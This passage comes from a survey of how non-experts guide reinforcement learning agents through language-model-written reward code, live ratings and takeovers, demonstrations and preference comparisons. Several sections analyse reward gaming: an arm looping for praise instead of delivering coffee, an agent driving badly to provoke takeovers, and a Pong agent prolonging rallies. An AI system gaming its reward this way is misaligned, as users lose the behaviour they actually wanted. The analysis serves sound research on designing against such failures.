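| Cost | A query for each new episode, but only one training run | Few queries, but a training run for every candidate |
| Inspectability | Anyone can read the prompt and the answers, but there is no formula behind them | The code shows every term and weight to someone who can program |
| Flexibility | Can apply ideas that are hard to measure, such as politeness, though Kwon and colleagues allowed only yes or no | Can grade behaviour finely, but only with quantities the simulator provides |

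The cost of queries was a constraint in 2023, so Kwon and colleagues queried GPT-3 in batches for their two simpler games and reused the saved answers during training.

### Instructions that depend on the previous step

Suppose a user wants a kitchen robot to carry two apples and two eggs to the sink, alternating between them. The robot has already brought one of each. If it brought the egg last, it should fetch an apple next; otherwise, it should fetch an egg. But the scene looks the same either way. A *flat* reward depends only on the current situation and action, so it must give fetching an apple the same reward in both cases and can't express the instruction.

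Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, prove this in general form and split the reward in two. The agent has a list of subtasks, such as "pick up an egg". A high-level policy chooses the next subtask and a low-level policy carries it out, each with its own reward:

high-level reward = r_H(previous subtask, situation, next subtask)

low-level reward = r_L(situation, current subtask, action)

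The high-level reward can favour delivering an apple after an egg. The low-level reward can penalise closeness to a stool only while the robot is fetching or delivering an egg, which was another of the instructions. An engineer could also make alternation expressible by adding the last delivery to the description of the situation, so whether a reward can express alternation depends on what that description contains. Splitting the reward into two levels makes this addition unnecessary, but somebody still has to supply the list of subtasks.

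The language model writes only the part of the reward that concerns the user's instruction, and the system adds this part to an existing task reward. The system discards code that won't run and policies that don't finish the task. Unlike Eureka, the system makes no revisions and needs no fitness function while writing the reward.

One experiment tested whether a language model could write a flat reward for a task that flat rewards can express. The agent had to make a salad, chopping the tomato first, then the onion, then the lettuce. A flat reward can express this order because the chopped ingredients remain visible, and one written by experts produced the right order every time. GPT-4o, the language model in these experiments, wrote 24 flat candidates. The reported percentages imply that ten of them led to a finished salad, and only one of those ten followed the order. The other 14 had invalid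 code or never led to a finished salad. Of the 24 hierarchical candidates, 14 led to a finished salad and 13 of those followed the order.

Qian and colleagues print one of the flat salad rewards, and it contains a mistake that few users could find. The code swaps the horizontal and vertical parts of each move, so it checks the square to the agent's left when the agent moves up. The comments beside the code describe the chopping order correctly.

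The researchers also recruited 40 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for online studies, and kept the responses of the 30 who passed attention checks. Half judged the salad task, and the rest judged a simulated rescue robot that had to deliver all supplies of one type before switching to the other and avoid danger zones while carrying them. Participants read the instructions, watched four or six videos without knowing which method produced each, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched the instructions.

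| Instruction | Flat reward | Hierarchical reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chop in the given order | 1.70 | 4.47 |
| Finish one type of supply first | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue task overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |

Ratings for avoiding danger zones were similar. The videos showed only policies that had finished the task, so the ratings leave out the candidates that failed. Participants also judged behaviour against sentences the researchers had written. High ratings mean the agent followed the sentence, but they are little evidence of whether a person's own sentence would have captured what they wanted.

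### Adding video to the loop

Some behaviour is easier to recognise than to measure. A four-legged robot told to trot may earn a high reward for moving forward while pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs. Sadikoglu and colleagues' system, ROOT, therefore records each trained policy from several angles and has a vision-language model describe where the movement departs from the instruction. It stores every reward program with its results in a tree. In response to three prompts, a language model then proposes, criticises and settles on the next change. It may go back to an earlier program if recent ones made things worse.

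The researchers supplied a short description as the input for each of the seven tasks, such as "Hop forward as fast as possible." Some descriptions also named the gait and which legs should move together. No person commented on the behaviour during the search. At the end, raters saw pairs of videos and chose the one that better matched the description.

The raters compared ROOT with a pool of five other systems on three unusual gaits and preferred it in 51% to 63% of the pairs, leaving out ties. The lower figure is close to an even split. A panel of vision-language models also scored alignment on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the record of earlier experiments lowered the average score from 3.98 to 2.80, and removing the video feedback as well lowered it to 1.84.

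Sadikoglu and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings can't establish correct coordination by themselves. The panel gave one of the other systems 4.17 for a pacing gait, although its policy scored only about 7% on a measure that combines staying upright, speed, foot contacts and smoothness. A model that accepts the wrong gait during the search could also steer later revisions towards that gait.

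### "Carry the coffee carefully"

Now give the robot arm from the first section the instruction "carry the coffee carefully". To turn it into code, a language model has to make choices like these, invented for illustration:

| Choice | One guess | Another guess | Would a video show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs care | The coffee | The coffee, the laptop and the person | Only if the laptop and the person are in the scene |
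| How to detect a spill if the simulator has no liquid | Tilt | Tilt and sudden braking | Partly, if the arm brakes hard |
| How much tilt matters | More than 5° | More than 30° | The tilt, but not the limit |
| How heavy the penalty is | 0.5 points per degree over the limit, at every step | 20 points, once | No |
| When the rule applies | On every trip | Only when the cup is full | Only if the video includes an empty cup |

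Two programs that both look like reasonable translations of "carefully" can favour opposite behaviours, depending on their numbers. Suppose the arm loses 1 point per step and can make either a slow trip of 16 steps, never tilting the cup more than 3°, or a fast trip of 10 steps, four of them at a tilt of 15°. With the 5° limit and the penalty per degree, the slow trip scores −16 and the fast one −10 − (4 × 10 × 0.5) = −30. With the 30° limit and the single penalty, the slow trip still scores −16, but the fast one scores higher, at −10.

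The laptop doesn't appear in either program. An arm trained on either could keep the cup level and still save four steps by going over the keyboard instead of taking the detour.

Real generated code contains similar guesses. For the rescue robot, one reward that Qian and colleagues print subtracts 5 points for carrying supplies through a danger zone, and another, written for the same instruction, subtracts 1. A comment in the code calls the 5 points a "User defined penalty". ROOT makes some of its choices before it writes any code, when it expands the user's sentence into a longer specification with physical signals to measure and failures to expect. Its procedure has no step at which the user reviews this specification.

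### Fluent code and hidden guesses

The main objection to this form of guidance is that a language model can turn a vague sentence into working code without showing how much of the code is guesswork. A human helper who was unsure about the laptop might ask the user, but the generated program already has a number for everything, and the user can't tell which numbers reflect their wishes.

Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that a more detailed instruction doesn't necessarily help, because its words still have to correspond precisely to something the agent can measure or do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' finding about extremely detailed goal descriptions suggests the same. For example, "don't let it slosh" is clearer to a person than "carefully", but a simulator that doesn't model liquid has no variable for sloshing.

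Users don't have to inspect the guesses if they can watch the behaviour and say what is wrong with it. Ma and colleagues tried this with a simulated humanoid learning to run. They gave the language model a person's written comments on what to correct, instead of the automatic summary. Twenty people unfamiliar with the work then compared videos of the result with videos of a humanoid trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the corrected one, which ran a little more slowly but had a safer and more stable gait.

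This works well for faults that are visible in the video. Anyone watching the fast trip would see the cup tilt and could ask for a steadier hand. But a video of the arm crossing an empty table would not show that the reward ignores laptops. People who tuned Hungry Thirsty rewards on a few placements missed faults for the same reason. Searching for revealing situations, as He and Dragan do, could supply the missing videos. Each correction also requires another round of training, and the language model has to estimate again how much steadier the user wants the hand to be. Another option is to ask the user about such points before training, as in reflective dialogue.

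The evidence that users can do this for themselves is thin, because people mostly judged the results of instructions that somebody else had written:

| Study | Source of the words that trained the agent | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | Ten users' own explanations of examples | Supplied the words and rated their agents |
| Ma and colleagues | Task descriptions, plus a person's corrections for the humanoid | Twenty people compared videos |
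| Qian and colleagues | Scripted instructions | Thirty people rated videos |
| Sadikoglu and colleagues | Scripted instructions | Raters compared videos |

Participants supplied the words themselves only in the pilot by Kwon and colleagues, where the agents negotiated over small objects in a text-based game. None of these studies followed a lay user who described a robot's task, watched the result and corrected it until satisfied.

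### When to start with words

Words work best when the behaviour has a familiar name or a definite order. In a set of simple two-player games, Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 no examples and asked it which outcomes gave both players equal rewards. Agents trained on its answers always chose such an outcome. Similarly, demonstrating "trot" or "tomato before onion" would take more effort than saying it. It also helps to make the first attempt in a simulator, where a bad guess does no damage.

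Amounts are harder to put into words. Kwon and colleagues give the example of a person who would accept no less than 32.4% of a sum but would struggle to name that figure, and who could more easily say which offers they would take. Similarly, the user of the coffee robot can name the cup, the laptop and the person in one sentence, which is enough to identify the features to include, but would find it hard to say how many extra seconds a steadier cup is worth. It makes more sense to show them two trips and ask which they prefer.

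## Praising, advising and taking over while the agent acts

A user who can't say how far the agent may tilt a cup can still react when it tilts the cup too far, and live guidance relies on such reactions. The user watches the agent learn and presses a button for good or bad, gives advice, or takes the controls, and the agent adjusts its policy as they go. The hard part is interpreting a button press, because people don't seem to use the button to give ordinary reward, which the agent could simply add to its total.

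### How people use a reward button

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot moved between a shelf, a table and an oven and handled flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Participants couldn't tell it what to do. They could only use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment, and click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The learning algorithm ignored which object they clicked and treated every reward as applying to the state of the whole kitchen.

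All but one participant succeeded, but many used the button in ways the algorithm couldn't interpret. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of the robot. There was no achievement to reward, so they could only have meant "use this next". The instructions described the messages as feedback, but for eight people, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object the robot had last used.

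Participants also praised more than they criticised, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly, so its progress doesn't explain the bias. Some said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have criticised less because they felt ignored when the robot showed no immediate reaction to criticism. People gave more rewards per action as training went on, apparently because they noticed that the rewards were working, whereas the researchers had expected feedback to become rarer.

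These participants were not all novices, since they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average. But *How people talk when teaching a robot* (Tsui, Scassellati and colleagues, 2009) also found early feedback when people spoke to a physical robot. People talking to a robotic dinosaur didn't wait for it to finish an action, and their tone and words depended on how well it had done so far.

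One remedy is to give people a separate way to tell the agent what to do next. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in a second study also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, added such a guidance channel to Sophie's Kitchen and reported that the robot learned significantly better on several measures. The MIT Media Lab's project summary, *Sophie's Kitchen*, suggests that an agent could also make its plans clearer by looking at the object it is about to use, so that people who reward an action in advance know what they are rewarding.

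*People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two accounts of how people teach with rewards. In one, a teacher uses rewards to shape behaviour through the learner's reward mechanisms, as one might train an animal with treats. In the other, which the paper supports, a reward is a message about which behaviour the teacher wants. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) had tested a similar contrast with a virtual animal-training task. People gave feedback on isolated actions in one experiment and on a learner that changed over time in another. The results favoured a model in which feedback comments on the action over one in which the learner tries to maximise reward.

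### Looping for praise

The difference matters because an agent that adds up praise can earn more by repeating a praised step than by finishing the job. Suppose, as an invented example, that the coffee-carrying arm is one step away from the coaster. The user gives 1 point for each step towards the coaster and stays silent when the arm moves away, and the session ends when the cup is down. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing now earns 1 point. Moving back and forward for ever earns

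0 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.9³ + 0 + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.7.

The arm therefore does best by never delivering the coffee. To prevent this, the user would have to subtract more than 0.71 points for every step back, which would be hard for people who prefer praising to criticising. Shortening the planning horizon makes finishing the better choice only if the discount factor is below about 0.62. At 0.75, the value used in Sophie's Kitchen, looping would still earn about 1.7 points.

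A person watching the arm rock back and forth would soon stop praising it, but a reward model trained on their earlier praise would keep rewarding it. Several systems use such a model to continue training after the person has left. The rocking is a simple case of a wider problem, in which an agent learns to win approval instead of doing what the user wants.

The user in this example made no mistake by their own standards, since they praised each step forward for being a good step. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) point out that the task is much harder if the numbers have to work as reward. Someone who sees the agent create a problem would have to subtract more for that one action than they later give in total for the good actions that limit the damage, so in effect they would have to keep track of the numbers they give over the whole trajectory.

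### A rating, a comparison or a label

Three methods avoid the loop by giving the signal another meaning.

**TAMER**, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, treats it as a rating and learns to predict it. If F(s, a) is the predicted rating of action a in situation s, and the user gives the rating f, a simple version of the update is

F(s, a) ← F(s, a) + α[f − F(s, a)],

where α sets how far the prediction moves. At α = 0.5, a first rating of 1 moves the prediction from 0 to 0.5, and a second moves it to 0.75. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted rating and doesn't add up future ratings. One step from the coaster, it compares about 1 for going forward with 0 for going back, and delivers the cup. The user does all the looking ahead, so they have to recognise a good step before it pays off. Deep TAMER, a later version, predicts the rating with a neural network and can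 therefore work from images.

**COACH** treats the signal as a comparison with what the agent currently does. Reinforcement learning has a name for this quantity, the *advantage*:

advantage = expected return after this action − expected return under the current policy

Many algorithms estimate the advantage and make an action more likely when it is positive and less likely when it is negative. COACH uses the person's signal f in its place:

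θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, π(a | s) is the probability of the chosen action, and ∇ log π is the direction to change θ to make that action more likely. Suppose that two moves are equally likely, each has one number expressing the policy's preference for it, and the step size α is 1. One press of +1 raises the probability of the praised move from 50% to 73%, and a second press raises it to 82%. Under this reading, the user's standards can rise as the agent improves. The user may reasonably praise a clumsy delivery while the arm usually drops the cup, then criticize the same delivery once the arm usually holds on to it.

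**Policy shaping** treats the signal as a label that says whether the action was right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, assume that each label is correct with probability C. If the agent has no prior opinion about an action, and d is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, the probability that the action is right is

P(right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d).

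With C = 0.8 and d = 3, this is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.985. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Three approvals have probability 0.8³ if the action is right and 0.2³ if it is wrong. An approval and a disapproval together multiply both probabilities by the same amount, so they cancel out.

| Labels for one action | d | P(right) if C = 0.8 | P(right) if C = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 disapproval | −1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
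| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 approval | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 3 approvals | 3 | 0.985 | 0.65 |
| 13 approvals, 10 disapprovals | 3 | 0.985 | 0.65 |

The formula gives the 23 labels in the last row as much weight as three approvals in a row, but a person who disapproved of the same action ten times out of 23 is probably not right 80% of the time. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, but Cederborg and colleagues note that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Three approvals based on one misunderstanding would still produce 98.5% confidence.

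The agent also learns from the task's own reward. It combines this with the feedback by multiplying the probabilities that the two sources give each action, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Suppose its own experience gives the detour around the laptop a probability of 30% and the short route over it 70%. With C = 0.8, three approvals of the detour raise its probability to 46%, and one disapproval of the short route raises it further, to 68%. Griffith and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the teacher has only one right action in mind for each situation, so approving the detour also counts against the short route. Under that assumption, the three approvals alone would raise the detour's probability to 96%.

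The methods also differ when a user approves of a step early in training and disapproves of the same step later:

| Reading of the signal | Meaning of +1 | Effect of +1 early on and −1 later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | One more point for the total | The estimated reward ends up somewhere in between |
| TAMER | The user rates this step 1 | The predicted rating ends up somewhere in between |
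| COACH | Better than the current policy | The step becomes more likely, then less likely |
| Policy shaping | Probably the right action | The labels cancel out, and the agent relies on its own experience |

### Policy shaping with a perfect teacher and with 26 people

Griffith and colleagues compared policy shaping with reward shaping, which turns each label into bonus points, and with two methods that use such points to influence which action the agent chooses. They tested the methods on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, on a scale where 0 means no improvement over learning without a teacher. Reward shaping scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher labelled half of the actions and 80% of the labels were correct, policy shaping was still the best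 method in Frogger, but reward shaping and one of the other two methods scored higher in Pac-Man.

Policy shaping also doesn't require anyone to decide how many points "yes, that's right" is worth. For reward shaping, the best value the researchers tried was 100 points in Pac-Man and 1 in Frogger. Somebody still has to estimate C, but a user may find it easier to say how often they make mistakes than to choose a point value.

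Cederborg and colleagues then tried the method with 26 volunteers from a university campus, using C = 0.7. The volunteers watched recorded games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers measured the labels' usefulness by an agent's average score over its first 1,000 games.

| Source of labels | First test board | Second test board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
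| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |

The people did better than the simulated teacher, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and disapproved of anything else, while people accepted several ways to win. Accepting several ways to win suits a method that judges each action separately, but would conflict with the assumption that only one action is right.

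The volunteers gave no label for about 30% of the actions. In general, the agent learned faster when it counted silence as approval rather than disapproval. This held even when the labels came from people who had been told that the agent would take silence to mean it could have done better. However, the recorded games were much better than random play, and an agent trained as if every recorded action were good also did better than one trained as if every action were bad. The result may therefore depend more on the quality of the games than on what people mean by silence. Pac-Man also paused after each action, so people had time to judge it, which they might not have with a moving robot arm.

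### Ten minutes of continuous rating

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested live rating without such pauses. Its participants were 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks, and each had ten minutes per task. They rated the agent continuously as it acted by moving the mouse up and down a scale instead of pressing a button. The tasks were a bowling game, a search for treasure in a maze, and hide-and-seek against a simple opponent.

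GUIDE treats the rating as ordinary reward and adds it to the reward from the game:

reward = human rating + game reward

A neural network meanwhile learns to predict the ratings, and it replaces the person when the ten minutes are up. The scoring in the two maze games discourages the agent from looping to collect praise. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching its target, while a rating can't exceed 1, so even the best ratings would only cancel the step penalty. The coffee-carrying task has no such score to discourage looping.

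The methods performed similarly in bowling. In the maze games, agents with human ratings succeeded much more often than agents that learned from the game reward alone. Agents trained by the 15 participants who did best on a set of cognitive tests had a success rate up to 30% higher. Agents trained by all 50 participants also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. That comparison favours GUIDE, because its agents also learned from the game reward, while the Deep TAMER agents learned only from the ratings.

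People who scored higher on the cognitive tests, especially those on mentally rotating and fitting shapes, tended to train better agents. This is a problem for household products, because the same robot would learn well from one family member and badly from another.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the ratings from those 50 people and found that the same person often rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. They explain this by saying that people reward exploration at first and later expect the agent to head for the goal. The ratings alone can't establish this, because inattention would also produce inconsistent ratings.

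Pref-GUIDE compares ratings only with others from about the same time, so the comparisons stay the same if a user rates everything lower in the last minute than in the first. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. In each pair, the behaviour with the higher rating counts as preferred, unless the ratings differ by less than 5% of the user's range, in which case the behaviours count as equal. A reward model trained on these pairs lets the agent keep training after the user leaves.

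With ratings from the 15 participants who did best on the cognitive tests, the method outperformed GUIDE in all three tasks. Removing the short windows made the results worse, which supports the idea that participants' standards drift. With all 50 participants, however, the method did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt, which suggests that turning ratings into comparisons doesn't correct for poor ratings.

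Ji and Chen got their best results by training a separate reward model for each person and having all 50 models vote on every pair. In the two maze games, the resulting agents outperformed agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts. Everyone here wanted the same thing, so their disagreement was mostly noise. When people disagree because they want different things, a vote would remove the preferences that a personal robot should learn. The method also needs ratings from many people, so it wouldn't work with a single user.

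### Advice from someone who isn't sure

Advice can reach the agent before it makes a mistake, but a user may be unsure of it. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, let an advisor express doubt separately from disagreement. An opinion about an action divides one unit between belief that the action is good, disbelief and uncertainty. A fourth number, the *base rate*, is the probability that the action is good when nobody has an opinion. The agent converts the opinion into a probability:

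probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

The example is a frozen lake, drawn as a grid, where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. It can move in four directions, so the base rate is 0.25. If an advisor is certain that moving right leads into a hole, disbelief is 1 and the probability is 0. If another advisor puts belief at 0.6 and uncertainty at 0.4, the probability is 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. An advisor with no idea puts uncertainty at 1, and the probability stays at 0.25.

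An ordinary probability doesn't capture this last distinction. An advisor who says "50%" may have good evidence that the odds are even, or may know nothing about the square. In the second case, the agent should give the advice little weight.

Few users could split an opinion into exact numbers, so Dagenais and David calculate the uncertainty from the distance between the advisor and the square in question, treating advisors as less sure about squares farther away. The base rate comes from the structure of the problem. The method then merges the opinion into the agent's policy. In tests with simulated and human advisors, even uncertain advice led to higher rewards and more efficient exploration. Distance is a convenient proxy for uncertainty on a lake, but someone sitting right next to the coffee robot can still be unsure whether a five-degree tilt is safe.

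### Taking the controls

When a car is heading for a wall, a low rating comes too late. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, let the user take over at any time by holding down a button. The agent learns from these takeovers and needs no reward at all. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent drives while the user watches.
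2. When the user takes over, the system records both what the user does and what the agent would have done.
3. Training moves the value of the user's action towards +1 and the value of the agent's rejected action towards −1.
4. It also passes these values back to earlier steps, including those where the user didn't intervene.
5. The policy learns to choose actions with a high value.

The fourth part uses a standard rule of reinforcement learning with the reward left out:

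Q(s, a) → γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows. If γ = 0.9 and the best action in s′ is worth 1, the value of the action that led there moves towards 0.9, and the value of the action before it moves towards 0.81. When Peng and colleagues removed this update, the success rate in one driving simulator fell from 86% to 22%.

A preliminary experiment tested a simpler scheme, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the user is driving. The agent learned nothing useful, however often people helped. It could collect the reward by driving badly so that the person would take over. This is the same problem as the praise loop, except that the reward comes from takeovers instead of praise. Proxy Value Propagation avoids it by giving the agent's own bad action a value of −1.

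It still treats steps without a takeover as acceptable. Under the rule above, a step that leads straight into a rescue can even gain a high value, because the rescuing action is worth 1. It is therefore best for the user to take over when the mistake begins, before the situation becomes critical.

Five students tested the method in driving simulators and a simple maze. In the simulator mentioned above, the agent reached its destination in 86% of unfamiliar scenes after 40,000 training steps, and a person was in control for 37% of those steps. The same underlying algorithm, trained on a handwritten reward for a million steps, succeeded in 70% of scenes. It also crashed about 1,740 times during training, compared with 77 under human supervision. The best of three other methods that learn from takeovers succeeded in 47%, though the researchers ran each of those methods only once. The students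 rated how well the agent followed their intentions at 4.8 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the best rival method.

The five participants were non-experts in a limited sense, since they all had a driving licence and experience with video games, and had to complete at least ten successful practice runs in each environment. The method assumes that the user can do the task well, and Peng and colleagues found that poor demonstrations harm learning.

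Their analysis of safety during training suggests that the user's attention matters even more than their skill. The share of steps with an unwanted action is at most the share where the user misses one, plus the user's own error rate multiplied by the share of time they are in control. Suppose the user misses an unwanted action on 2% of steps, makes a mistake on 1% of the steps they drive, and drives 37% of the time. The limit is then 2% + 0.37%, or about 2.4%, and most of it comes from the unwanted actions the user missed.

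### When live guidance suits a user

Live guidance works best when the user can see mistakes as they happen and training takes minutes rather than days. Rating suits behaviour that the user can judge but not perform, such as the movement of a robot's joints. Taking over suits tasks that the user can do, especially when letting the agent make a mistake would be dangerous. Neither method tells the agent the reason for the user's feedback. If a user steers the agent's cup around a laptop and then presses the approval button, they still haven't told the agent that the laptop was the reason, so some later methods combine corrections with speech.

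Because users take time to react, their feedback can be applied to the wrong action. If the arm passes over the laptop in one second and the user reacts in two, the agent links the disapproval to moving over the bare table beyond it. The arm may then avoid that part of the table and keep crossing the laptop. Zhang and colleagues shifted all ratings back by two seconds in bowling and one second in the other games, based on tests on themselves. TAMER-style methods instead spread each signal over a window of recent actions, which in Deep TAMER runs from 0.2 to 4 seconds before the signal. A fixed shift is simple, but people react at different speeds, and participants with quicker reflexes tended to train better hide-and-seek agents.

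Tired users react late or not at all, and the agent's behaviour can tire them. Peng and colleagues removed random variation from their agent's actions because people found the jitter exhausting to monitor. When they restored the variation in one simulator, participants had to drive for nearly twice as many steps and the success rate fell from 73% to 20%. Peng and colleagues also limited each session to an hour, with at least three hours' rest afterwards.

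A tired user also stops reacting, and their silence may mean that the action was fine, that they couldn't decide, or that they weren't watching. Proxy Value Propagation gives an unattended agent the same signal as a perfect one. One warning sign is that a mistake the user used to react to returns whenever nobody intervenes. Pausing training while the user is away would be safer than treating every unwatched step as approved.

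Users also change their signals in response to the agent's progress. Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people stopped praising an agent once it seemed to have learned the task. In Sophie's Kitchen, by contrast, people gave more rewards as they saw the robot improve. An algorithm designed for users with a fixed standard can misinterpret either habit. For example, a user might stop praising the arm because it now carries the cup well. If TAMER counted each silence as a zero, it would then lower its predicted rating, and the arm might start trying worse ways to carry the cup.

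## Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

A user who demonstrates a task or compares two recorded trips can work at their own pace instead of reacting within a second, and the agent doesn't have to interpret their silence. But the system has to infer what the user wants from a small number of examples, and its conclusions depend on what it assumes about how people demonstrate and choose.

### From a demonstration to a reward

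*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that explains somebody's behaviour. It can't assume that the person behaves perfectly, because one clumsy demonstration would then rule out the true reward. Most methods assume instead that people choose better trajectories more often than worse ones, but not always:

P(trajectory | w) ∝ exp(β × total reward of the trajectory under the weights w)

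Inverse reward design uses a similar formula for designers, and β again expresses how reliable the person is. With β = 0.25, the three routes from the first section's table have these probabilities:

| Demonstrated route | With the user's weights | With the two weights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Wide detour | 73% | 73% |
| Over the laptop | 27% | 0.5% |
| Close past the person | 0.5% | 27% |

A demonstration of the detour, the user's favourite route, is equally likely under both sets of weights, so it doesn't help to distinguish them. A demonstration of the route over the laptop is about 55 times as likely under the user's weights. If both sets seemed equally likely beforehand, this demonstration raises the probability of the user's weights from 50% to 98%. But the inference depends on its assumption. Someone who minded the laptop more than the person, but momentarily forgot about it, would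 give the same demonstration, which would lead to the same confident but wrong conclusion.

### From a comparison to a reward

A *preference query* shows the user two trajectories, A and B, and asks which is better. The standard formula for the answer is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(user prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two trajectories, and the probability that the user picks A depends only on the difference between them. If they are equal, the user picks A half the time. If A's total is 2 points higher, this rises to 88%, and at 4 points higher, to 98%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

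Suppose the coffee-carrying arm has two hypotheses about its user and considers them equally likely. Under the first, the user minds the arm crowding a person, and a path far from the person is worth 2 points more than a path close to them. Under the second, the user doesn't mind, and the paths are worth the same. The user would then pick the far path with probability 0.88 or 0.50. They pick it, and Bayes' rule gives

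P(user minds) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 0.64.

The answer raises the probability of the first hypothesis only from 0.50 to 0.64, because a user who didn't mind would also have picked the far path half the time. Five such answers in a row would raise it to about 0.94 if the user's mistakes are independent. If the user had picked the close path, the probability would have dropped to 0.19.

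### Comparisons at scale

Early systems learned from comparisons on small problems, often with features that somebody had chosen by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the features with neural networks that predict reward from the agent's observations and actions. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
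2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't compare them.
3. Training adjusts the reward model so that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the person's answers.

The third process minimises a loss, which for each answer is −log of the probability that the formula assigned to the person's choice. The loss is 0.13 if that probability was 88% and 2.1 if it was 12%, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they make slips even when one clip is clearly better. This assumption keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

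| Task | Comparisons | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Contractors, except in two tasks where one of the researchers answered | Usually only slightly less effective than error-free simulated answers |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors | Mixed, from beating standard training in one game to never passing the first level in another |
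| A simulated robot doing backflips | 900 | The researchers | Repeated backflips, landing upright |

The contractors, who were unfamiliar with the algorithm, read one or two sentences about the task and then took three to five seconds per answer, for a total of between 30 minutes and five hours. Their work showed that untrained people can judge behaviour against a goal that an expert has described to them. The backflip, which nobody had a reward for, took less than an hour, but the researchers gave that feedback themselves, so it isn't evidence about non-experts.

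The questions have to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues asked them all at the start, using simulated answers, the reward model was trained only on the agent's early behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the same rally going forever.

### Choosing the next question

A user will answer a few dozen questions at most, so the choice of questions matters. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs of clips for which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

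A more principled criterion is *information gain*, the amount by which the system expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the system knew which hypothesis was true

Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. For the cup, the two hypotheses might give these predictions:

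| The user chooses between | P(far path) if they mind crowding | P(far path) if they don't | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paths that are equally far from the person | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| A far path and a close one of the same length | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 bits |
| A far path and a much closer one that saves two steps | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 bits |

In the first row, "far path" stands for either one of the two options. The system can't predict which one the user will pick, but the answer would teach it nothing, so it shouldn't choose questions only by how hard the answers are to predict. The last question is the best because each hypothesis predicts a different choice. In that row, the close path loses 4 points for crowding the person if the user minds crowding, while the far path loses 2 points for its two extra steps under both hypotheses. Either answer would leave one hypothesis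 at 88%.

### Features that demonstrations leave out

Someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee has to watch the cup, the laptop, the person and the height of the arm all at once. They may keep the cup level every time but pass the laptop at a different distance on each trip. An *underspecified feature* is one that matters to the user but that their guidance so far has not taught reliably. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, replace the single β in the demonstration formula with a separate one for each feature:

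P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ)

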